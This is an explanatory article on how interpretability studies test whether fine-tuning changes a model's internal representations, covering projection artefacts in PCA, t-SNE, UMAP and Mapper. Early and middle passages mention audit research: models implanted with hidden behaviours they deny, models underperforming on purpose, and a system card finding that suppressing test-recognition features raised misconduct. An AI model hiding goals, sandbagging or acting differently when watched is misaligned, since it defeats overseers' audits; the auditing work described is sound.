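# Does fine-tuning change a model's internal structure, or only the picture of it? How interpretability studies test the difference

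## What it means for fine-tuning to change a representation

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a narrower dataset or objective. A company will train a language model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it to answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. A research group may fine-tune a smaller model to flag offensive tweets. The model before fine-tuning is the base model. Researchers can give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same text and compare the numbers that each computes along the way to see what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues call the study of such changes model diffing in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

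Published studies often make strong claims about how fine-tuning changes representations. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, transforms the geometry of the model's internal representations. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) concludes that fine-tuning a classifier of offensive tweets reorganised its internal space into separate regions that line up with its predictions. Both claims may well be right, but they depend on methods of viewing data that nobody can see directly, and the choice of method can produce part of the result.

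The question matters in practice because developers audit their most capable models for unwanted behaviour before release, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes that audits can miss it. Asking the model is not enough. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the model does not admit to when asked. Many of the behaviours that worry auditors arise during fine-tuning, so Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, argue for examining what changed between two models instead of studying one alone. They also describe an exercise in which auditors had to identify which two of five models underperformed on purpose, and classified one of the five correctly. An auditor with a misleading picture of a model's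 internals can investigate a change that never happened or approve a model that did change.

### From a sentence to a point

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with the model's weights, which are values set by training, and passes the result on. The list of numbers that a layer computes for an input is the representation of that input at that layer. In RoBERTa-Large, the model that Rair and colleagues studied, the list has 1,024 entries. They took it from the final layer, at the marker that opens the text, because the part of the model that classifies text as "offensive" or "non-offensive" uses that list.

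Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 1,024 fix a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The distance between two points is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The test set in this study held 3,057 tweets, and each tweet gives one point, so together they form a point cloud. Fine-tuning on 6,592 other tweets changes the weights, and the same 3,057 tweets then give a second cloud, in which each point corresponds to one in the first.

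Nobody can view either cloud directly, because each point has 1,024 coordinates and a scatter plot shows only two. There are 523,776 pairs of coordinates to choose from, and an arbitrary pair will show very little. If two points differ in a direction unrelated to the axes, a plot of two coordinates captures on average 2/1,024 of the squared distance between them, or about 0.2%. Researchers therefore choose their axes more carefully, or replace the cloud with a graph or a summary number. Any map from the full space to a few dimensions is called a projection, and it always loses information.

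### Geometry and topology

Geometry concerns distances and angles, including how far apart two tweets are, how tightly a class clusters, and whether the cloud of points is round or long and thin. Topology concerns the properties that survive bending and stretching without tearing or gluing. These are which points connect, how many separate pieces there are, and how many loops. A circle and a long ellipse have different geometry but the same topology. Cutting the circle once changes its topology because it removes the loop.

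Some papers call geometric properties topological. *On the Relation Between Fine-Tuning, Topological Properties, and Task Performance* (Yavas, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) lists isotropy among the "topological properties" of a model's representations. Isotropy is the degree to which the vectors spread evenly over all directions, which is a geometric property. Squeezing a round cloud of points into the shape of a cigar sharply lowers its isotropy, but the cloud remains one piece without holes. A "topological" change reported on the basis of isotropy alone therefore shows only that the spread of the vectors has changed.

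Strictly speaking, a finite set of points has no interesting topology, so 3,057 distinct points are just 3,057 separate pieces. To study how they connect, a researcher must add a rule for when two points count as joined, such as lying closer than some threshold. Mapper, the method that Rair and colleagues used, joins local clusters that share points, while persistent homology runs through all distance thresholds in turn. Rair and colleagues describe topological analysis as a matter of how points connect "rather than how far apart they are", which is true of an ideal shape but only partly true of a finite set of points. Their own clustering step needs a distance. They chose one based on angles, and a different choice could give different pieces.

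### Two points in the plane

Two inputs in two dimensions are enough to show the ways a view of a representation can mislead. Suppose the base model places the inputs at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a researcher looks only at the horizontal axis.

| | Positions in the plane | Distance apart | Seen on the horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | −1 and 1 |
| After a 90-degree rotation | (0, −1) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 and 0 |
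| After a vertical move apart | (−1, −3) and (1, 3) | 6.3 | −1 and 1 |

In the second row, training has rotated the whole plane by 90 degrees, which sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x). The distance between the two points is still 2, so any rule that connects points based on distance gives the same result as before. But their horizontal coordinates, which used to be well separated, are now equal, so a researcher who relies on that axis will wrongly report that fine-tuning merged two categories.

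The third row shows the opposite case. One point has moved down by 3 and the other up by 3, which more than triples the distance between them. If points closer than 3 count as joined, one piece has become two. The points' positions on the horizontal axis are still −1 and 1, so the researcher looking at that axis reports no change.

An artefact is a feature of a result that comes from the method of viewing or analysis and is absent from the representations. The merger in the second row and the stability in the third are both artefacts of projection. Other methods can produce artefacts too. Minder and colleagues compared models using a crosscoder, a dictionary of directions fitted to both models at once. They traced a set of concepts that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model to the crosscoder's loss function. Rounding numbers can also produce artefacts, as the next part shows.

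### Four separate claims

The statement that fine-tuning changed a representation can mean any of four things:

- the numbers changed;
- the structure changed, meaning the arrangement of the points relative to one another;
- the structure changed more than chance, or the mere size of the update, would produce;
- the change matters to what the model does.

**The numbers changed.** This is almost always true after training, and comparing the two models directly on the same inputs shows whether it is. Training can still leave many weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* compared released checkpoints and found that 2.8% of weights were unchanged after one supervised fine-tuning run and 36.3% after one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

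The count in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allows for the coarse 16-bit format in which many laboratories store weights. This matters because rounding in that format can erase small adjustments. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports a first round of experiments in which 77–98% of the weights never moved for this reason, so the remaining changes were an artefact of the rounding. Even so, each entry of a representation depends on a great many weights, so changing a modest share of them is enough to shift nearly every point in the cloud.

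To show that fine-tuning changed a model's structure, a study needs a comparison that ignores differences that don't affect the model's behavior. Rotation is the standard example of such a difference. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A. Rotate every input, so that x becomes Qx, and replace A with AQᵀ. The layer then computes AQᵀQx, which equals Ax because QᵀQ is the identity for any rotation Q. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on running language models with 4-bit numbers, relies on a theorem that extends this to a whole transformer, the standard design of language models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a model rotated in this way gives the same outputs as the original. Two models can therefore behave identically even if every coordinate differs. LayerNorm, a common rescaling step, limits which rotations work because it subtracts the average of the coordinates,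 which treats one direction differently from the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, as a result, an arbitrary rotation of LayerNorm's input does not simply rotate its output.

Researchers partly choose which other differences to treat as meaningless. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a similarity score should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not every invertible linear map, since such a map may stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that uniform scaling preserves all angles and multiplies all distances by the same factor. Minder and colleagues saw scaling in practice, with larger vectors in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B than in its base version. A fixed distance threshold could then split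 the chat model's cloud of vectors into more pieces even though its shape had not changed.

Ignoring rotation can also hide changes that affect the model's behavior. Rotating a representation leaves the outputs the same only if the later weights rotate to compensate, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that they will. If the later layers stay the same, the model's answers can change even though a similarity score that ignores rotation remains perfect. A study of structure should therefore state which transformations it treats as no change.

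**The structure changed more than chance or size would produce.** Any large enough disturbance of the weights moves the points around, and a different sample of inputs or a different random seed gives a somewhat different picture. The evidence needed is a null model, a version of the data or procedure in which the claimed effect is absent by construction. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for Earth-observation data, replaced each fine-tuning update with a random one of the same size. It scored how far the dominant directions of the weight matrices survived. The score averaged 0.388 and 0.366 for the two main kinds of matrix after real fine-tuning, against 0.667 and 0.721 after random updates, so training had disturbed those directions more than its size alone implies. (One small model, Presto, went the other way.)

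A null model can also show that a measure barely responds to anything. Altaf examined an earlier argument that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weights, roughly the number of directions they use. A random update of the same size also barely changed the effective rank, but it cut the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%, so a stable effective rank doesn't show that an update was superficial.

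**The change matters to behaviour.** The only direct test is an intervention, in which researchers alter the structure in question, leave the rest alone, and check whether the outputs change. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are "inherently correlational" and that a tidier structure could also reflect overfitting.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran such an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, using questions like "What month is four months after June?" The model encodes the numbers involved as positions on circles. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9% and made the circles cleaner. Their fit to an ideal circle, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose by 0.23 on average, against about 0.04 for comparison circles that the model does not rely on. The cleaner circles do not seem to explain the gain in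 accuracy, however. When the researchers copied the fine-tuned model's coordinates on such circles into the base model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%, no better than when they copied a random set of directions. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The measurement and the test did not cover the same circles, since the 0.23 is for circles that encode the sum, while the copied circles encode the two numbers being added.

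Behaviour can also change while the internal structure stays the same. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the dropped rules, which had made up half of their output choices. Internally, they still treated a dropped rule and its permitted synonyms as equivalent, and this equivalence began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. An auditor would have needed to examine both outputs and representations to see that the models had almost stopped using the dropped rules long before they began to lose them.

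Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* illustrates these distinctions in an audit of a commercial model. On ordinary chat prompts, the internal features that grew most between an early and a final snapshot largely tracked the formatting of the conversation, so the change was large but of little interest. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct, features for fake or fictional content were among those that grew most. To test whether this growth affected behavior, the auditors suppressed these features and other directions that they associated with the model's recognition of tests. Misconduct rose from none in 100 scenarios to as much as 8–9% for some directions, but stayed at zero when they suppressed ten random features. The random features matched the other features in strength but not the directions that the auditors had derived from pairs of contrasting prompts, so the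 control is tighter for the feature results.

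## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can create or hide structure

Most pictures of a model's representations come from one of three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the representations, treated as points, onto the plane where they spread out most. t-SNE and UMAP instead arrange the points in the picture so that near neighbours stay close together. Any of the three can show structure that the original points lack or hide structure that they have. Comparing two models adds another problem, because the researcher must decide which model determines the view.

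### PCA

PCA first centers the data by subtracting the average point. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. A PCA plot shows each point's coordinates along two components, usually the first two, and drops the rest.

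PCA applies the same linear map to every point and never moves two points further apart than they are in the full space, so a clear gap between two clusters in a PCA plot means there is a gap in the full space too. But clusters that overlap in the plot may still be separate in the full space, because PCA discards directions of low variance, which can still carry information.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on one dataset and then on another, and tested whether the model's activations reflected which came first. A linear probe, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary through the full space, could tell the activations for the two datasets apart. On a plot of the first two principal components, they overlapped completely. Those components held under 7% and under 6% of the variance, and the first ten together held under 30%. Someone who saw only the plot would have concluded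 that the model kept no trace of the order.

PCA also uses only the variances and covariances of the data, so very different datasets can have the same components. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show three datasets with identical principal components: a single round-edged blob, a mixture of several blobs, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. A component is a direction of high variance, and showing that it corresponds to anything the model uses requires other evidence.

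### Random walks and plots of training checkpoints

Researchers also use PCA to draw a model's path through training. They save checkpoints, treat the weights or outputs at each one as a point, and project the sequence onto its leading components. The result is often a smooth arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk with no preferred direction gives the same arc, so the arc alone doesn't show that training had two phases in which the model headed one way and then turned.

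Their random walk takes n steps in d dimensions, and each step is independent of the others:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

Stack the positions as the rows of a matrix X and the steps as the rows of a matrix R. Then SX = R, where S has 1 on the diagonal and −1 just below it, so that it subtracts each position from the next. It follows that X = S⁻¹R. The shape of the projected path depends on the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, the table of dot products between positions (centring aside), and

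XXᵀ = S⁻¹ R Rᵀ S⁻ᵀ

The high dimension matters because independent random steps are almost at right angles when d is much larger than n. With step lengths normalised, RRᵀ, which holds the dot products between steps, is then close to the identity matrix and drops out. The remaining matrix, S⁻¹S⁻ᵀ, contains no random numbers and reflects only that each position equals the previous one plus a new step. Its inverse, SᵀS, has 2 along the diagonal (except in one corner) and −1 on either side, and for long walks the eigenvectors of such a matrix are cosines. So the walk's coordinate on component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

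The first component is thus half a cosine wave and the second is a full one. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more complex Lissajous curves, the figures traced by two oscillations of different frequencies. By the formula, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. A two-dimensional plot therefore captures about three quarters of the variance even when the path is random and has thousands of dimensions. A high share of explained variance is not evidence that the path is simple. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the result by simulating 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The simulated coordinates generally differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines.

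Real training has a direction, but its path in a PCA plot can still look much like a random walk. Researchers trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. Its projected path in the middle of training strongly resembled that of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance, as it would for a walk with steady drift. An arc or a turning point in a plot of fine-tuning checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of distinct phases.

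Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to solve regression tasks from examples in the prompt, and varied the number of distinct tasks in the training data. In some runs, the model seemed to approach ridge regression, a general method, and then turn towards a method that relies on memorising the training tasks. The turn appeared in a plot of the models' outputs, made by fitting a single PCA to all the runs. The plot's two components captured only 27.5% of the variance.

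Carroll and colleagues warn that such turning points can be Lissajous artefacts, and they trusted this one only because a measurement that doesn't involve PCA agreed with it. The models' error on unfamiliar problems fell and then rose again, reaching its minimum at the turn. The bend also depended on the number of training problems, which the random-walk explanation doesn't predict. Evenly spaced checkpoints gave quite different curves from a set concentrated early in training. A study that plots fine-tuning checkpoints could compare its plot with a PCA-free measurement and try different sets of checkpoints, both with little extra work.

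### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange points

t-SNE builds its picture in five steps:

1. For each point i, convert the distances to all other points into probabilities, with p(j|i) proportional to exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²). Near points get high probabilities, and the probabilities for each i sum to 1.
2. Choose the width σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity.
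3. Average p(j|i) and p(i|j) to get one affinity for each pair.
4. Place the points on the page and compute affinities there too, this time in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²).
5. Move the points around until the affinities on the page match the original ones as closely as possible.

UMAP works similarly. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight that decays with how much farther away that neighbour is than the closest one. It then lays out the resulting graph by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

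t-SNE and UMAP are designed to preserve neighbourhoods and lose most other information. Because the width of each point's neighbourhood adapts to local density, a tight cluster and a loose one can come out about the same size, and the distance between clusters in the plot means little. The plot can therefore look quite different from a PCA plot of the same data. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) followed Pythia language models of several sizes through pretraining. The models' paths overlapped in the PCA plot, because the top components capture changes that all sizes share, while t-SNE emphasised local differences and kept the paths apart. The models differed in the lower components, which the PCA plot leaves out.

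### Why t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Earlier work had proved that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters when the data contain them. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) asked the converse question of whether someone who sees clusters in a t-SNE plot can conclude that the data contain them.

Their answer relies on the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the affinities computed in the first step above. The constant multiplies each exponential term for point i by exp(−C/2σ_i²), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Because the affinities stay the same, the picture does too.

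For example, suppose points are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 10 apart across clusters. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 100, gives distances of about 100.0 and 100.5. Every point is now nearly the same distance from every other, so the clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE produces exactly the same plot. The silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster separation that runs from −1 to 1, falls from 0.9 to about 0.005.

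Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a defined clustering, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original and whose possible t-SNE pictures are identical at every perplexity. So even a perfectly clustered picture can come from data with almost no separation between clusters. They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and the two plots were hard to tell apart.

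The impostor keeps the rank order of all distances, so the plotted clusters reflect some real structure, but the plot doesn't show how strong they are. This insensitivity to cluster strength can be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE filters it out. But it is a serious problem when comparing two models. If fine-tuning turned a faint separation between offensive and non-offensive tweets into a wide one, t-SNE could draw the same two clusters before and after.

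t-SNE can also make a tiny change look large. When all points are nearly the same distance apart, almost everything in the picture depends on small differences between distances. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two pictures t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can come from datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. They demonstrated this with 200 points and differences of about 1%, which gave strikingly different plots. These were deliberately constructed cases, but near-equal distances are common in high-dimensional data.

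Adding a single point to a dataset can hide its clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, two typical points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the average, so the new point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed.

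They ran a related test on 2,225 BBC news articles, using 1,024-dimensional vectors from RoBERTa, the type of model used for the offensive-tweet classifier. Adding 220 such points roughly halved the silhouette score of the articles' topics in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not have this effect, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing clusters. Absorbing outliers is also a weakness, however. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. If fine-tuning moved a few rare inputs far from everything else, a t-SNE plot could easily hide the change.

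UMAP seems to share most of these faults, although the evidence is experimental and Bergam and colleagues call it preliminary. UMAP drew much the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, with some changes in position. It was also highly unstable on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE, but adding several could change the shape of the clusters considerably.

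### Testing a picture by disturbing the data

One way to test which parts of a plot to trust is to change the data slightly and see what moves. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) freeze the existing plot, introduce a new point, and compute where it would land. When they moved the new point steadily from the centre of one cluster to the centre of an overlapping one, its position in the plot jumped abruptly near the midpoint. Inputs that belong partly to both clusters therefore look like firm members of one. They call this jump an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity. They also describe a fracture-inducing discontinuity, in which a low perplexity breaks smooth data into small spurious clumps.

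They propose a score for each problem. The perturbation score measures how far a plotted point moves when its input moves a moderate distance, and high values mark points whose cluster membership is doubtful. The singularity score measures sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, and many high values scattered across the plot suggest that the perplexity is too low.

To test the perturbation score, they gave an image classifier ordinary photographs and pictures of textures unlike anything in its training data. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. The score identified these misplaced points with an average AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is accurate enough to flag possible misplacements, but not to confirm that an individual point is placed correctly.

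For the singularity score, they simulated eight clusters and raised the perplexity until the high scores dropped. The Davies–Bouldin index, which is lower for tighter and better-separated clusters, fell from 0.5982 to 0.3038. This improvement is encouraging because the simulated data did contain clusters. On data with unknown structure, it would be weak evidence of clusters, since t-SNE can produce tight clusters from data that barely have any.

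The computing time is manageable. Singularity scores for 5,000 images took 15.9 seconds on a laptop. Exact perturbation scores took 35.2 seconds per point, or about two days for the full set, but an approximation combined with pre-screening reduced the average to 0.47 seconds per point.

Both scores assume that adding or changing one point leaves the rest of the picture nearly unchanged. This assumption failed when Bergam and colleagues added their single point. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption by deleting a point from datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, which shifted the overall layout by roughly 3% to 7%. So it seems reasonable for ordinary points, but the scores could miss the effect of an unusual point that is a near neighbour of all the others.

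In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) instead disturb the whole dataset by resampling the points, duplicating outliers or adding noise. They then redraw the picture and measure how well it preserves neighbourhoods. They repeat each disturbance ten times at each strength, on five datasets, with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve all pairwise distances.

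PCA did worse here than in the single-point test. Continuity measures how well true neighbours remain neighbours in the plot, with 1 being perfect. In data from 6,188 worm cells, continuity among the most sensitive points fell from 0.87 to 0.76 when duplicated outliers made up 10% of the data. Duplicates amounting to only 1% erased all but one of the developmental paths visible in the original PCA plot. This is consistent with Bergam and colleagues' result, because a point at the average adds no variance and leaves PCA's axes unchanged, whereas copies of extreme points add a lot of variance and can tilt the axes.

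t-SNE generally preserved neighbourhoods better than UMAP, but it too was fragile in places. A small amount of noise blurred the paths in the worm data, and duplicating 2% of the blood cells as outliers changed the apparent clusters. Hasan and colleagues offer no universal threshold for an acceptable change, because what counts as damage depends on the conclusion that a researcher wants to draw. None of their datasets consists of language-model representations, so the method transfers to fine-tuning studies more readily than the numbers do.

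### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A plot that represents one model well can still mislead when readers compare it with a plot of another model. With PCA, a researcher has to choose which points determine the axes.

| Axes fitted to | What the plot can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Each model separately | The main directions of variation within each model | The two plots use different planes, so their coordinates aren't comparable |
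| Both models together | Both clouds in the same coordinates, including any overall shift | An overall shift, or longer vectors in one model, can dominate the axes |
| The base model only | What became of the base model's main directions | New structure outside the plane is invisible |
| The fine-tuned model only | Whether structure that is prominent after training was already there | Structure that faded during training may not appear |

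Fitting PCA separately before and after fine-tuning can make a small change look large. Suppose a cloud of points has variance 9 along one direction and 8.5 along another, and fine-tuning reduces the 9 to 8. The cloud has hardly changed, but its first and second components swap, so the second plot looks like the first turned on its side. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same line, so either plot may be mirrored.

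These problems also affect numerical measures. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, either by imitating worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning. They report that supervised fine-tuning caused much more internal drift than reinforcement learning did. Their measure, the PCA shift, applies PCA to each model's hidden states, takes the average projection onto that model's own axes, and compares the averages. It can change because the hidden states moved, the axes rotated, or an axis flipped sign. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) later used the same measure.

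The results from Huan and colleagues suggest caution in interpreting the size of the shift. On tasks that need little reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model and a model trained on solutions with long reasoning had almost the same shift (36.9 and 38.2), but their average accuracies were 53.2% and 21.1%. A third model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had a shift of 113.7, about three times that of the second model, but was more accurate, at 29.0%.

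Their broader conclusion still looks right, because other measures support it. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also changed the models' output probabilities less, which they measured without PCA. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured the principal angles between the base and fine-tuned models' feature subspaces. These angles are zero when two subspaces coincide, and flipping or swapping axes within a subspace doesn't change them. They were consistently small after reinforcement learning and considerably larger after supervised fine-tuning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained to forget specific data, likewise paired a PCA shift with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale.

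**Joint fits.** Pooling the two clouds gives them common axes, but the pooled covariance contains an extra term. For clouds of equal size it is

(Σ_base + Σ_tuned)/2 + δδᵀ/4

where the Σ terms are the covariances of the two clouds and δ is the difference between their averages. Suppose no direction in either cloud has variance above 4, and fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 10 to every point. The extra term contributes a variance of 25 along δ, so the first component points almost exactly that way. The plot shows two separate islands, one for each model, even though the arrangement of points within each cloud is unchanged. Vector length matters too. If fine-tuning doubles the length of every vector, the tuned cloud has four times the variance and largely determines the axes.

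Centring each cloud before pooling removes the δ term. *DecodeShare* (2026) centres and pools activations from different tasks within one model, because separate fits would give misaligned axes. A study of two models could do the same and also rescale each cloud, if it reports the shift and the change of scale separately.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) fits two components to a reference model alone, then projects the further-trained model into that fixed plane. This avoids flips and swaps, and any movement in the plot is real movement along directions that mattered before training. But the plot would not show a new distinction that training created at right angles to the plane, as with the two points that moved apart vertically in the earlier example. *Least but not Last* (2026) keeps more information by expressing each layer's fine-tuned outputs in the base model's singular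 directions instead of reducing them to two components. It also separates changes of size along those directions from changes in the directions themselves.

t-SNE and UMAP make the choice harder. Separate runs have no common coordinates at all. In a joint run, an overall shift larger than the usual distance between neighbours means that each point's nearest neighbours all come from its own model, and the plot splits into two islands for that reason alone. Standard t-SNE can't project a second model into an existing picture, because it produces positions for a particular set of points and no rule for placing others. UMAP software can place new points, but only by their resemblance to the old ones, so a new kind of structure has nowhere to go.

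These plots are safest when they only illustrate a measurement made elsewhere. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures drift as the distance between the two models' average representations in the full space, and uses the corresponding distance in the PCA plane only for display. The full-space distance doesn't depend on a choice of axes, but it measures only how far the average moves, so it would miss a cloud of points that splits in two while its average stays in the same place.

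## How Mapper turns a point cloud into a graph

Mapper, which Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced in 2007, draws a graph instead of a scatter plot. Each node is a cluster of nearby points, and an edge joins two nodes that share at least one point. Mapper clusters the points in the full space, which avoids some of the distortions of PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and its users often present it as a way around them. But it still starts with a projection, usually to a single number per point, and the choice of projection can add or remove pieces and loops in the graph.

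### The algorithm

1. Choose a lens, a function that gives each point a number. It could be one coordinate, a principal component or the length of the vector.
2. Cover the range of lens values with r intervals, each overlapping the next by a fraction p of its length.
3. For each interval, collect the points whose lens values fall inside it. This is a bin. Points in an overlap go into two bins.
4. Cluster each bin separately, using distances in the full space. Each cluster becomes a node.
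5. Draw an edge between two nodes if their clusters share a point.

If r intervals with fractional overlap p cover lens values that span a range R, each interval has length R/(r − (r − 1)p). *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (Loughrey, Orr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of four intervals with 20% overlap on the range from 0 to 1. Each has length 5/17, so the first two are [0, 5/17] and [4/17, 9/17]. With 50 intervals and 50% overlap, a common choice for language models, each interval covers about 3.9% of the range and nearly every point falls in two intervals.

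The usual clustering method is DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions by linking those closer together than a chosen radius, and discards isolated points as noise. The user therefore has to choose a distance measure, a lens, a number of intervals, an overlap, a clustering radius and a minimum cluster density.

### Twelve points on a circle

In a simple example, twelve points are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, at 0°, 30°, 60° and so on. The lens is height, and two points belong to the same cluster if a chain of steps between points, each shorter than 0.6, connects them. Adjacent points are 0.52 apart and the next-nearest pairs are 1 apart, so only adjacent points are linked directly.

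With the intervals [−1, −0.4], [−0.6, 0.6] and [0.4, 1], the bottom bin holds the five points from 210° to 330°, and the top bin holds the five from 30° to 150°. The points in each of these bins form one cluster. The middle bin holds three points on the left of the circle and three on the right. The two groups have the same heights but are at least 1.7 apart in the plane, so they form two clusters. The left cluster shares the point at 210° with the bottom cluster and the point at 150° with the top one. The right cluster shares the point at 330° with the bottom cluster and the point at 30° with the top one. These shared points connect the four nodes in a loop, which is the right topology for a circle.

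Other settings give other graphs:

| Position of the circle | Lens | Bins | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the origin | Height | [−1, −0.4], [−0.6, 0.6], [0.4, 1] | Four nodes in a loop |
| Around the origin | Height | Three equal bins, no overlap | Four isolated nodes |
| Around the origin | Height | One bin | One node |
| Rotated by 15° | Height | [−1, −0.4], [−0.6, 0.6], [0.4, 1] | Four isolated nodes |
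| Rotated by 15° | Height | [−1, −0.1], [−0.65, 0.65], [0.1, 1] | Four nodes in a loop |
| Around the origin | Vector length | One bin, since all lengths are equal | One node |
| Moved up by 2 | Vector length | Three equal bins, 25% overlap | Four nodes in a loop |

The rotation breaks the loop even though it changes no distances. The heights become ±0.26, ±0.71 and ±0.97, and none of these falls in an overlap, so no two clusters share a point. Widening the overlaps from 0.2 to 0.55 restores the loop, because adjacent points differ in height by at most 0.52 and so can no longer lie on opposite sides of an overlap.

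Most of the language-model tools described below use a vector's length, also called its norm, as the lens. Rotating the cloud about the origin doesn't change these lengths, but shifting the cloud can. When the circle is centred on the origin, all twelve points have length 1, so they share a bin and form a single node, and the graph has no loop. When the circle is moved up by 2, the lengths run from 1 to 3 and the loop appears. If fine-tuning only added the same vector to every representation, a study using this lens could therefore report a new loop. Centring each cloud first would prevent that.

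Carrière, Michel and Oudot note in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper* (2017) that users commonly pick lenses whose values don't change when the data is rotated or shifted. One is eccentricity, the distance from a point to the farthest other point. It doesn't fully solve the problem either, because every point on this circle has eccentricity 2, so the graph is again one node.

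### What clustering in the full space secures

*TopoBERT* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) argues for Mapper over PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Mapper groups points that are close in the full space, while the other methods can place points side by side even when they are far apart in that space.

This argument works for the nodes. A chain of short steps in the full space connects any two points in a node, and groups that only have similar lens values, like the left and right sides of the circle, stay apart. The chain may be long, so points at opposite ends of a node can differ a lot, but the projection is not the reason they are in the same node.

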